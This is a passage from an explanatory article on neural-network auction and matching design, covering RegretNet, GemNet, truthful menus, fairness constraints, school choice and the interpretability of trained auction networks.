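They conclude that no truthful auction can match RegretNet's revenue with two bidders. That is true of 0.908, but this figure seems to be RegretFormer's. Wang and colleagues list it under RegretNet's name, with a regret of 0.00054 and a note that the table gives the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer. In *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, RegretFormer has exactly this revenue and regret, while RegretNet earns 0.889. Dütting and colleagues reported 0.878 for RegretNet in this setting. So RegretFormer's revenue exceeds the upper bound for truthful auctions, while both of RegretNet's results are below it, though 0.889 only just.

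The best truthful revenue for two bidders and two items therefore lies between 0.876 and 0.892. (Wang and colleagues give GemNet's revenue as 0.878 in a table and 0.8979 in their text, but the higher figure can't be right because it exceeds the upper bound.) RegretNet had beaten the best truthful auction then available by 0.016, and regret might have accounted for the difference. GemNet has no regret and still beats that auction by 0.014, so most of the gain can be achieved without regret.

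RegretNet itself overshoots the optimal revenue in a two-item auction that Andrew Yao solved in 2017. Each bidder values each item at either 3, with probability 0.3, or some higher number.

| Bidders | Higher value | Optimum | GemNet | RegretNet | RegretNet's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 12.7400 | 12.7400 | 12.8052 | 0.0095 |
| 2 | 5 | 9.1504 | 9.1504 | 9.1738 | 0.0085 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4774 | 7.4774 | 7.5017 | 0.0055 |
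| 2 | 3.5 | 6.7221 | 6.7221 | 6.6799 | 0.0094 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.8309 | 7.8309 | 7.8370 | 0.0383 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.9840 | 7.9830 | 7.9980 | 0.0396 |
| 8 | 4 | 7.9996 | 7.9996 | 8.0000 | 0.0363 |

The ceiling matches the optimum to four decimals in every row, and RegretNet's revenue exceeds the optimum in six of the seven. In the top row, it does so by 0.065 with a regret of less than 0.01. Allowing some regret can evidently raise revenue by several times the amount of regret, as the square-root formula would suggest.

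### Truthful menus for one buyer

Other networks avoid regret altogether because their structure allows only truthful auctions. Dütting and colleagues built one for a single buyer, called RochetNet, alongside RegretNet. Its weights are simply a menu. Option $k$ gives the buyer a vector $\alpha_k$ of chances of getting each item, at a price $\beta_k$, and her utility is

$$u(v) = \max\left\{0,\; \max_k\,(\alpha_k \cdot v - \beta_k)\right\}.$$

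A buyer's utility from each menu option is a linear function of her values. Her utility from the best option is the maximum of these functions, so it is convex, and its slope at any point is the allocation she receives there. The menu therefore meets Rochet's condition for truthfulness. For example, under the optimal menu for two items with uniformly distributed values, a buyer with values 0.75 and 0.05 gets a utility of 0.083 from the first item at a price of 2/3, and less than zero from the second item or the pair. The auction gives her the first item, and no other report would get her a better option.

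A hard maximum gives no gradient for the prices of unchosen options, so training replaces it with a softmax that spreads the choice over several options. The finished auction uses the hard maximum.

With one buyer, RochetNet loses no generality by using a menu, since a menu can represent any truthful auction. With several buyers, it works only if they do not compete for the goods, as with digital content. ICLR Blog Track's *Auction Learning as a Two Player Game* attributes the difficulty of handling more than one buyer to a gap in the theory, since truthful auctions of several items to several buyers have no equally simple description.

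### Affine maximizer auctions

Affine maximizer auctions handle several bidders by working from a list of complete allocations. Each allocation $a$ has a boost $c(a)$ and each bidder a weight $w_k$. The auction picks the allocation with the highest score, $\sum_k w_k b_k(a) + c(a)$. Bidder $i$ then pays for the difference her presence makes to everyone else's part of the score:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\left[\max_{a'}\Big(\sum_{k\ne i} w_k b_k(a') + c(a')\Big) - \Big(\sum_{k\ne i} w_k b_k(a) + c(a)\Big)\right]$$

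Her bid does not affect the first term. The rest of her utility is the score at her true values, divided by her weight, and the auction maximizes this when she bids honestly. With one item, weights of 1 and a boost of 0.5 for leaving the item unsold, the auction is a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5.

Sandholm and Likhodedov tuned weights and boosts for a fixed set of allocations. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson, 2022) also learns the allocations by gradient descent and allows them to be lotteries. AMenuNet, which Zhijian Duan and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a transformer to produce the weights, boosts and allocations.

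These auctions give up some revenue, because many truthful auctions do not have this form. The list is also a constraint. Three bidders and ten items allow more than a million ways of handing out whole items, and AMenuNet's designer has to fix the length of the list in advance, a limitation that *MIRT* (2026), a paper on auctions for content feeds, points out. Wang and colleagues compared AMenuNet with their own method:

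| Setting, values uniform on [0,1] | Separate Myerson auctions | AMenuNet | GemNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 additive bidders, 2 items | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 |
| 2 additive bidders, 5 items | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 |
| 3 additive bidders, 3 items | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 |
| 2 unit-demand bidders, 10 items | – | 1.291 | 1.429 |

### GemNet: menus that depend on the other bids

GemNet offers each bidder a menu that a network computes from the other bidders' bids. Her own bid only selects the best option for her, so she cannot gain by lying. Every truthful auction can take this form, so GemNet excludes none in principle. However, two bidders may choose the same item. Scaling down their shares afterwards would let a bidder's bid affect her own options, because it changes the others' menus and therefore their choices, and she might then gain by lying.

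Training makes such clashes rare by penalizing the menus that cause them. Wang and colleagues then remove the remaining clashes by changing prices. Suppose bidder 1 chooses item 1. Bidder 2 values the items at 0.6 and 0.5, and her menu offers item 2 for 0.3 or both items for 0.7. She prefers the pair, which gives her a utility of 0.4 rather than 0.2, so item 1 would be sold twice. If the pair costs 0.95 instead, she prefers item 2 alone.

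The new price must not depend on bidder 2's own bid. So for each bid of bidder 1 on a grid, a computer considers all of bidder 2's grid values together and looks for the smallest set of price changes that prevents every clash. This is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It always has a solution, because prices can be raised until bidder 2 buys nothing.

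To cover the values between grid points, the program makes each bidder's best option beat the others by a safety margin. Wang and colleagues limit how fast the network's menus can change as the bids change, and prove that with a large enough margin, no bidder's choice changes within half a grid step of a grid point. Every set of bids lies that close to some grid point. Larger margins require larger price changes, which can reduce revenue.

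The price adjustment limits GemNet's scale. With two bidders, two items and 100 levels per value, the plain method needs 10,000 programs that take nearly three hours each, or about three years if run one after another. Shortcuts that use the trained menus reduce this to 3,527 programs of about a second each. But the grid still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items, and the experiments stop at eight bidders and ten items.

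GemNet covers only additive and unit-demand bidders. If a bidder can put any value on any bundle, each menu option becomes a lottery over bundles, and ten items make 1,024 possible bundles, including the empty one. BundleFlow, which the same three researchers presented in 2025, generates such lotteries with techniques from diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. Unlike GemNet, it handles only one bidder.

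### Verifying and repairing a trained network

Another approach is to train a network much as before and then prove how much a bidder can gain by lying. Michael Curry, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues began this in 2020 with *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*. They used a modified RegretNet built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. One yes-or-no variable per unit records which case applies, and the rest of the network is linear. A mixed-integer program can then find the best misreport for a given valuation profile and prove that no better one exists. This gives the exact regret for that profile instead of an estimate, but it does not make the auction truthful.

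In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) build an exactly truthful version of RegretNet for single-item auctions without lotteries. Such an auction is truthful if a winner who raises her bid would still win, and if she pays the lowest bid that would have won.

Guo and colleagues train small allocation and payment networks with a penalty on regret, then discard the payment network. For every pair of bidders, a mixed-integer program searches all possible bids for a case in which one of them wins but would lose to the other if she raised her bid. Further programs search for cases in which raising the winning bid would leave the item unsold. If there are no such cases, the allocation rule passes the check and determines the payments. If there is one, the network can be trained further on that counterexample,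 or a repair can raise the winner's price. With this repair, a bidder who wins at 0.6, loses at 0.7 and wins again from 0.72 upwards would face a price of 0.72, and the item would stay unsold if she bid 0.6. None of the RegretNet auctions they report needed further training on counterexamples to pass the check.

The tests involve bidders with correlated values. Myerson's solution does not cover this case, and even approximating the optimum is NP-hard with three or more bidders. The table shows how far average revenue fell short of an upper bound that no truthful auction is likely to reach.

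| Bidders | Truthful RegretNet | Second-price auction with best reserve | Guo and colleagues' own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.2% | 0.26% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 0.36% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 2.4% | 0.87% |

Their own method trains a network to imitate a version of Myerson's rule adapted to correlated values, then verifies and repairs it in the same way. It requires the exact distribution, whereas RegretNet needs only samples. Guo and colleagues also used RegretNet mainly as a baseline and did little to tune it, so it might do better with more training. Still, with five bidders it earned less than a second-price auction with a well-chosen reserve, and verification took 21 to 100 minutes per auction.

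The method does not work for the auctions that Dütting and colleagues designed RegretNet to handle. When a bidder can win several items, checking that higher bids keep winning is not enough to establish truthfulness, and the lowest winning bid no longer gives the right payment. For several items and several bidders, GemNet is the general design with exact truthfulness, but only for auctions small enough for its price adjustment to handle.

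## Budgets, fairness, matching and the wider research programme

Exactly truthful designs such as GemNet rely on theory specific to one kind of auction. RegretNet's penalties are cruder but easier to adapt. A designer who can measure how badly an outcome breaks a requirement can add that measure to the training objective, as Dütting and colleagues did with regret. Researchers have since done this for budgets, fairness and markets without prices.

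### Bidders with limited money

A bidder with a private budget can lie about both what an item is worth to her and how much she can pay, which makes even a single item hard to sell. Suppose one buyer's value and budget are independent and both uniform on [0,1]. The best fixed price is 1/3, which earns only 0.148 on average because many buyers who want the item cannot afford it. The seller does better by also selling chances of winning. If the item costs 0.423 and a chance of winning it costs proportionally less, a buyer who values the item at 0.8 but has only 0.2 can buy a 47% chance. This pricing earns 0.192 on average, the same as the optimum that Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale derived in 2000.

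Feng, Narasimhan and Parkes (2018), in *Deep Learning for Revenue-Optimal Auctions with Budgets*, adapted RegretNet to bidders with budgets. Bidders report their budgets along with their values. The payment network computes an amount of money instead of a fraction of the reported value, so the design no longer guarantees individual rationality. Training therefore penalizes any loss to an honest bidder. It also penalizes any payment above her budget. Each penalty has its own multipliers, as regret does. A payment above the budget counts as an infinite loss, so regret is redefined to ignore any false report that would lead to such a payment.

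With one budget-constrained buyer and one item, the learned auction earned 0.196, about 2% more than the optimum, probably because it violated every constraint slightly. Average regret was about 0.003, truthful bidders lost 0.002 on average, and payments exceeded budgets by an average of 0.001.

The optimal auction for two unit-demand bidders and two items is unknown. In this setting, the learned auction earned 0.287, more than an existing ascending auction for such bidders. Feng and colleagues estimated regret by trying random lies instead of following a gradient. The estimate rose each time they doubled the number of lies per profile, from 0.0018 with 100 lies to 0.0029 with 1,600.

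### Fairness to the people who see the ads

In an advertising auction, the bidders are advertisers and the items are users who will see an ad. An auction that only maximizes revenue may show similar users very different ads. *ProportionNet* (Kuo, Curry and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Amit Datta and colleagues (2015) in which men received ads for better-paid jobs than women did.

Their fairness condition limits how differently the auction may treat two users $j$ and $j'$:

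$$\sum_i |z_{ij} - z_{ij'}| \le d(j,j')$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the chance that advertiser $i$ reaches user $j$, and the designer chooses a smaller $d$ for users who should receive more similar treatment. If two advertisers reach one user with chances 0.6 and 0.3 and another with chances 0.4 and 0.5, the difference is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. ProportionNet is RegretNet with an extra penalty for exceeding the limit. The penalty is more lenient than the condition, because for each user it counts only the advertisers more likely to reach that user than the other. In the example it counts 0.2 for each user, so the penalty would be zero under a limit of 0.25, even though the difference of 0.4 exceeds that limit. At $d=0$ the penalty and the condition agree.

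| Additive bidders, values uniform on [0,1] | Separate Myerson auctions | No fairness limit | Strictest limit ($d=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | 0.50 | 0.546 | 0.538 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.83 | 0.865 | 0.830 |
| 3 bidders, 4 items | 2.12 | 2.081 | 2.001 |
| 5 bidders, 4 items | 2.69 | 2.389 | 2.318 |
| 4 bidders, 6 items | 3.68 | 4.284 | 3.007 |

With two bidders and two items, strict fairness costs 4% of revenue. Theory gives a similar figure. If each bidder must be equally likely to get either item, only her total value for the pair matters, and the problem reduces to Myerson's single-item auction, with an optimal revenue of 0.839. Without the fairness limit, the best truthful revenue is between 0.876 and 0.892, so the true cost is between 4% and 6%. With one bidder, the best fair auction sells the two items as a bundle at a fixed price and earns 0.544, under 1% less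 than the best menu.

The results for larger auctions are less informative. Several of these auctions earn less than separate Myerson auctions even without a fairness limit, so training did not find good auctions in those cases. The 4.284 figure came with high regret. Kuo and colleagues expect more computing time to fix both problems.

Requiring fairness lowers revenue only slightly when all advertisers share the same bias. In one test, three advertisers valued two of four users more highly, by up to 1, because of an irrelevant trait such as gender. Requiring equal treatment of users who differed only in that trait lowered revenue from 4.037 to 3.996. The auction can charge all advertisers more for the favoured users without changing which advertisers reach them.

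Any such formula is only one view of what is fair. Peri, Curry and colleagues (2021), in *PreferenceNet*, instead learn the requirement from examples. They train a small network on allocations labelled acceptable or unacceptable to score new allocations between 0 and 1. RegretNet's objective includes a bonus for high scores. Peri and colleagues also ran two surveys. In one, 140 people judged whether allocations met a stated definition of fairness. In the other, 345 people chose between pairs of allocations without being given one.

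In a small test with ProportionNet's fairness condition, every allocation satisfied the condition, although the network had learned it only from examples. Minimum quotas for every bidder were harder to enforce with many additive bidders. Two design choices affect how far to trust the method. During training, the scoring network is retrained on new allocations that it has labelled itself, which can reinforce its mistakes. When Peri and colleagues chose which version of a trained auction to keep, they gave revenue a weight of only 0.1, and fairness and low regret 0.45 each.

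### Matching without money

Matching markets pair workers with firms, or students with schools, without using prices. A matching is stable if no worker and firm would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The standard method for finding a stable matching is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each worker applies to their favourite firm, each firm provisionally keeps its best applicant, and rejected workers apply to their next choice until there are no new rejections.

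The result is stable and workers have no reason to lie, but firms may. Suppose Ann prefers firm 1 and Bob prefers firm 2, while firm 1 prefers Bob and firm 2 prefers Ann. Both workers get their first choice. If firm 1 pretends that Ann is unacceptable, she applies to firm 2, which drops Bob, and firm 1 then gets Bob, the worker it prefers. Lester Dubins, David Freedman and Alvin Roth showed in the early 1980s that no mechanism can be both stable and truthful for both sides.

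*Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching* (Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network to look for compromises between making matches stable and removing incentives to lie. The network takes everyone's rankings, written as evenly spaced numbers, and computes the probability of each match. It has no payment rule, and its objective penalizes instability and incentives to lie instead of rewarding revenue.

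Regret cannot be computed from rankings, because they do not measure how much better one partner is than another. Ravindranath and colleagues instead require that no lie improve a participant's chance of getting her first choice, one of her top two choices, and so on down the list. The penalty measures how far a lie can raise any of these chances.

The instability penalty for a worker and a firm is the worker's expected gain from switching to that firm multiplied by the firm's expected gain from switching to that worker. With two workers and two firms, say each side values its first choice at 1 and its second at 0.5. If a worker and a firm rank each other first but the lottery separates them one time in five, each has an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the penalty is 0.01. If the lottery always separates them, the penalty is 0.25. The total penalty is therefore much lower when instability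 is spread thinly over many pairs.

Ravindranath and colleagues compare their networks with random serial dictatorship, a truthful but unstable mechanism in which participants choose partners in a random order. A designer can flip a weighted coin between it and deferred acceptance to get any mixture of their properties. The researchers report that their networks achieve substantially better compromises than these mixtures. However, the benchmark is weak because serial dictatorship suits markets where only one side has preferences, and in a two-sided market it can assign people partners they find unacceptable. The researchers used it because they knew of no better truthful mechanism.

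### MenuNet: truthful for students

*MenuNet* (Sun and Yokoo, 2026) applies the menu approach to school choice. For each student, a network uses the other students' preferences and the schools' priorities and capacities to compute the probability that each school is available to her. The student then goes down her own ranking and takes the first available school.

Suppose a student's favourite school is available with probability 0.3 and her second choice with probability 0.5, and she values them at 1 and 0.6. Ranking them honestly gives her an expected value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.51. Reversing the order gives her 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.45. Her report does not affect the probabilities, so an honest ranking is always best for her, however well the network is trained. Schools cannot misreport their priorities, which are fixed inputs.

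Deferred acceptance is also truthful for students. Sun and Yokoo replace it because real school systems have extra constraints, under which a stable matching may not exist. In their test case, schools may together exceed their capacities by a limited number of places. Deferred acceptance has to divide these places among the schools in advance, so some go unused at unpopular schools. Serial dictatorship uses them well but ignores priorities, so some students take places that higher-priority students wanted. MenuNet's training penalizes both problems, with extra weight on the worst-off students.

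Sun and Yokoo simulated markets with 10 schools and between 100 and 2,000 students. MenuNet wasted fewer places than deferred acceptance and caused less justified envy than serial dictatorship, but average student welfare was slightly lower than under either. Training for 1,000 students took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

As with GemNet, too many participants may choose the same option, but schools have no prices to raise. MenuNet limits each school's enrolment only on average. If 100 students each have a 0.6 chance of a place at a school with 60 places, the expected intake is 60, but independent draws would exceed it nearly half the time. Sun and Yokoo acknowledge that some probability tables meet the limit on average but can't be produced by any lottery over assignments that always meet it. They report that violations in their simulations were negligible.

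### What differentiable economics aims to do

The journal version of the RegretNet paper calls this work differentiable economics. In *Differentiable Economics*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, Martin Bichler and David Parkes set out two aims for the programme: designing rules, as RegretNet does, and predicting how people will behave under existing rules. To predict behaviour, researchers let simulated participants improve their strategies until none can gain by changing strategy.

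Following a gradient can fail badly at the second task. In a first-price auction, a winner who lowers her bid slightly pays less, so the gradient always points towards a lower bid. If her bid falls below the rival's, she loses, but the gradient does not include this sudden drop in her payoff. Networks trained this way learn to bid zero. Bichler and colleagues instead make random changes to a whole bidding strategy, measure how well each version performs, and move towards the better ones.

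Later work extends this to markets with several stages. Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2025) used reinforcement learning to find bidding strategies for two items sold one after the other to three risk-averse bidders, a case with no known formula. Researchers can rarely prove in advance that training will reach an equilibrium, and in some games it provably does not, but they can check whether the resulting strategies are close to one.

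*Differentiable Economics* lists applications to markets for data and to automated market makers in decentralized finance. Golowich, Narasimhan and Parkes (2018) had earlier adapted RegretNet to choose sites for public facilities when people may lie about where they want them. Auctions with several rounds remain a challenge.

### A theorem found with a trained network

Bichler and Parkes argue that machine learning could bring a "paradigm shift" in the strategic situations economists can analyse. But Hashimoto, Kuwahara and Nonaka (2025), in *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design*, write that the approach is "not yet well-known and appreciated by economic researchers". The three, from the University of Tokyo's economics faculty and graduate school, used it to find a new theorem.

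They trained RochetNet, the truthful menu network for one buyer, on three small problems with a unit-demand buyer. In each case the plots suggested that the seller should charge the same price for every item. They then proved this for any number of items whose values are independent and lie below $x$ with probability $x^{\alpha_j}$, where $\alpha_j$ can differ between items. With $A = \sum_j \alpha_j$, the best price and its revenue are

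$$p = (A+1)^{-1/A}, \qquad \text{revenue} = A\,(A+1)^{-(A+1)/A}.$$

For two items with values uniform on [0,1], both $\alpha$'s are 1 and $A=2$. The price is $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.577, and the revenue is about 0.385. This result agrees with the known optimum that RegretNet matched in its one-buyer tests.

The formula for the price is easy to derive. The buyer wants only her best item, whose value lies below $p$ with probability $p^A$, so a single price $p$ earns $p(1-p^A)$. It is harder to prove that no menu with different prices or lotteries earns more. Hashimoto and colleagues proved this with a dual problem, in which every valid solution gives an upper bound on revenue. They solved the two-item uniform case numerically, once with a linear program and once with neural networks, and recognized simple formulas in the plots. They then checked by hand that a general version of these formulas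 gives a bound equal to the single-price revenue. The central formula is Myerson's virtual value for the buyer's best item.

They also studied values uniform on $[c, c+1]$. A single price is optimal exactly when $c$ is at most a threshold, which is 1 for two items and about 1.31 for three. The result explains another of RegretNet's test cases, two items with values on [2,3], where a single price earns at most 2.113 and the optimum is 2.137.

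Hashimoto and colleagues admit that someone might have found such a simple mechanism without a computer, but think deriving it from first principles would have been nearly infeasible. In this example the network supplied a good guess, and the theorem does not depend on the network's accuracy.

### Looking inside a trained auction

A seller using a learned auction directly has no such proof. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, argue that this hinders adoption. An auction's rules determine what advertisers pay, what users see and what the platform earns. These relationships are explicit in conventional rules but hard to read from a neural network's weights. Kong and colleagues don't document the effect on adoption, but they offer a way to inspect a network after training.

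They studied CITransNet, the attention-based auction network, with two bidders and five items. For each bidder-item pair, one layer of the network produces 64 numbers that are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers also use to study language models, rewrites them as a combination of at most 32 "features" from a dictionary of 512. Little was lost in the rewriting, since putting the new numbers back into CITransNet changed total payments by only 0.0005 on average.

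A language model then wrote a short description of each feature and linked it to an outcome such as revenue or a bidder's utility. In a separate session, the model used the description to predict which auctions would activate the feature. When it predicted that an auction would, it was right 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Kong and colleagues then switched each feature off, halved it and doubled it. For 165 of the 512 features, the linked outcome moved steadily in the predicted direction.

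They also searched for profitable lies after changing each of the 165 features. Strengthening a feature significantly raised regret in 26 cases and lowered it in 17. The largest effects came from features linked to bidders' utility and to the share of value they pay. Doubling one of these raised average regret by 0.033, far more than the regret that RegretNet's developers report.

In a separate single-item network, one feature was almost inactive whenever Myerson's auction would leave the item unsold. Training had not used Myerson's rule, so the network had learned something like a reserve price from the revenue objective alone. Doubling this feature moved the allocations closer to Myerson's, but only by 0.0014 on average.

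The audit can show a seller which parts of a network affect incentives, but two thirds of the features passed no test for such an effect, and many feature descriptions were poor. It does not provide the kind of guarantee that GemNet does.

### Simulated bidders and real markets

The evidence for these designs comes from simulations. Feng and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues, and Sun and Yokoo all drew participants' values or preferences from distributions they chose. Peri and colleagues did the same with bids because little auction data is public. The people they surveyed judged allocations but did not bid in an auction. Kuo and colleagues call their models "quite stylized" and suggest using real-world data next. In 2026, Kong and colleagues still treated wide deployment on web platforms as a future goal.

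In a live market, advertisers who bid thousands of times a day could look for profitable misreports by trial and error, and their values might drift from the training distribution.
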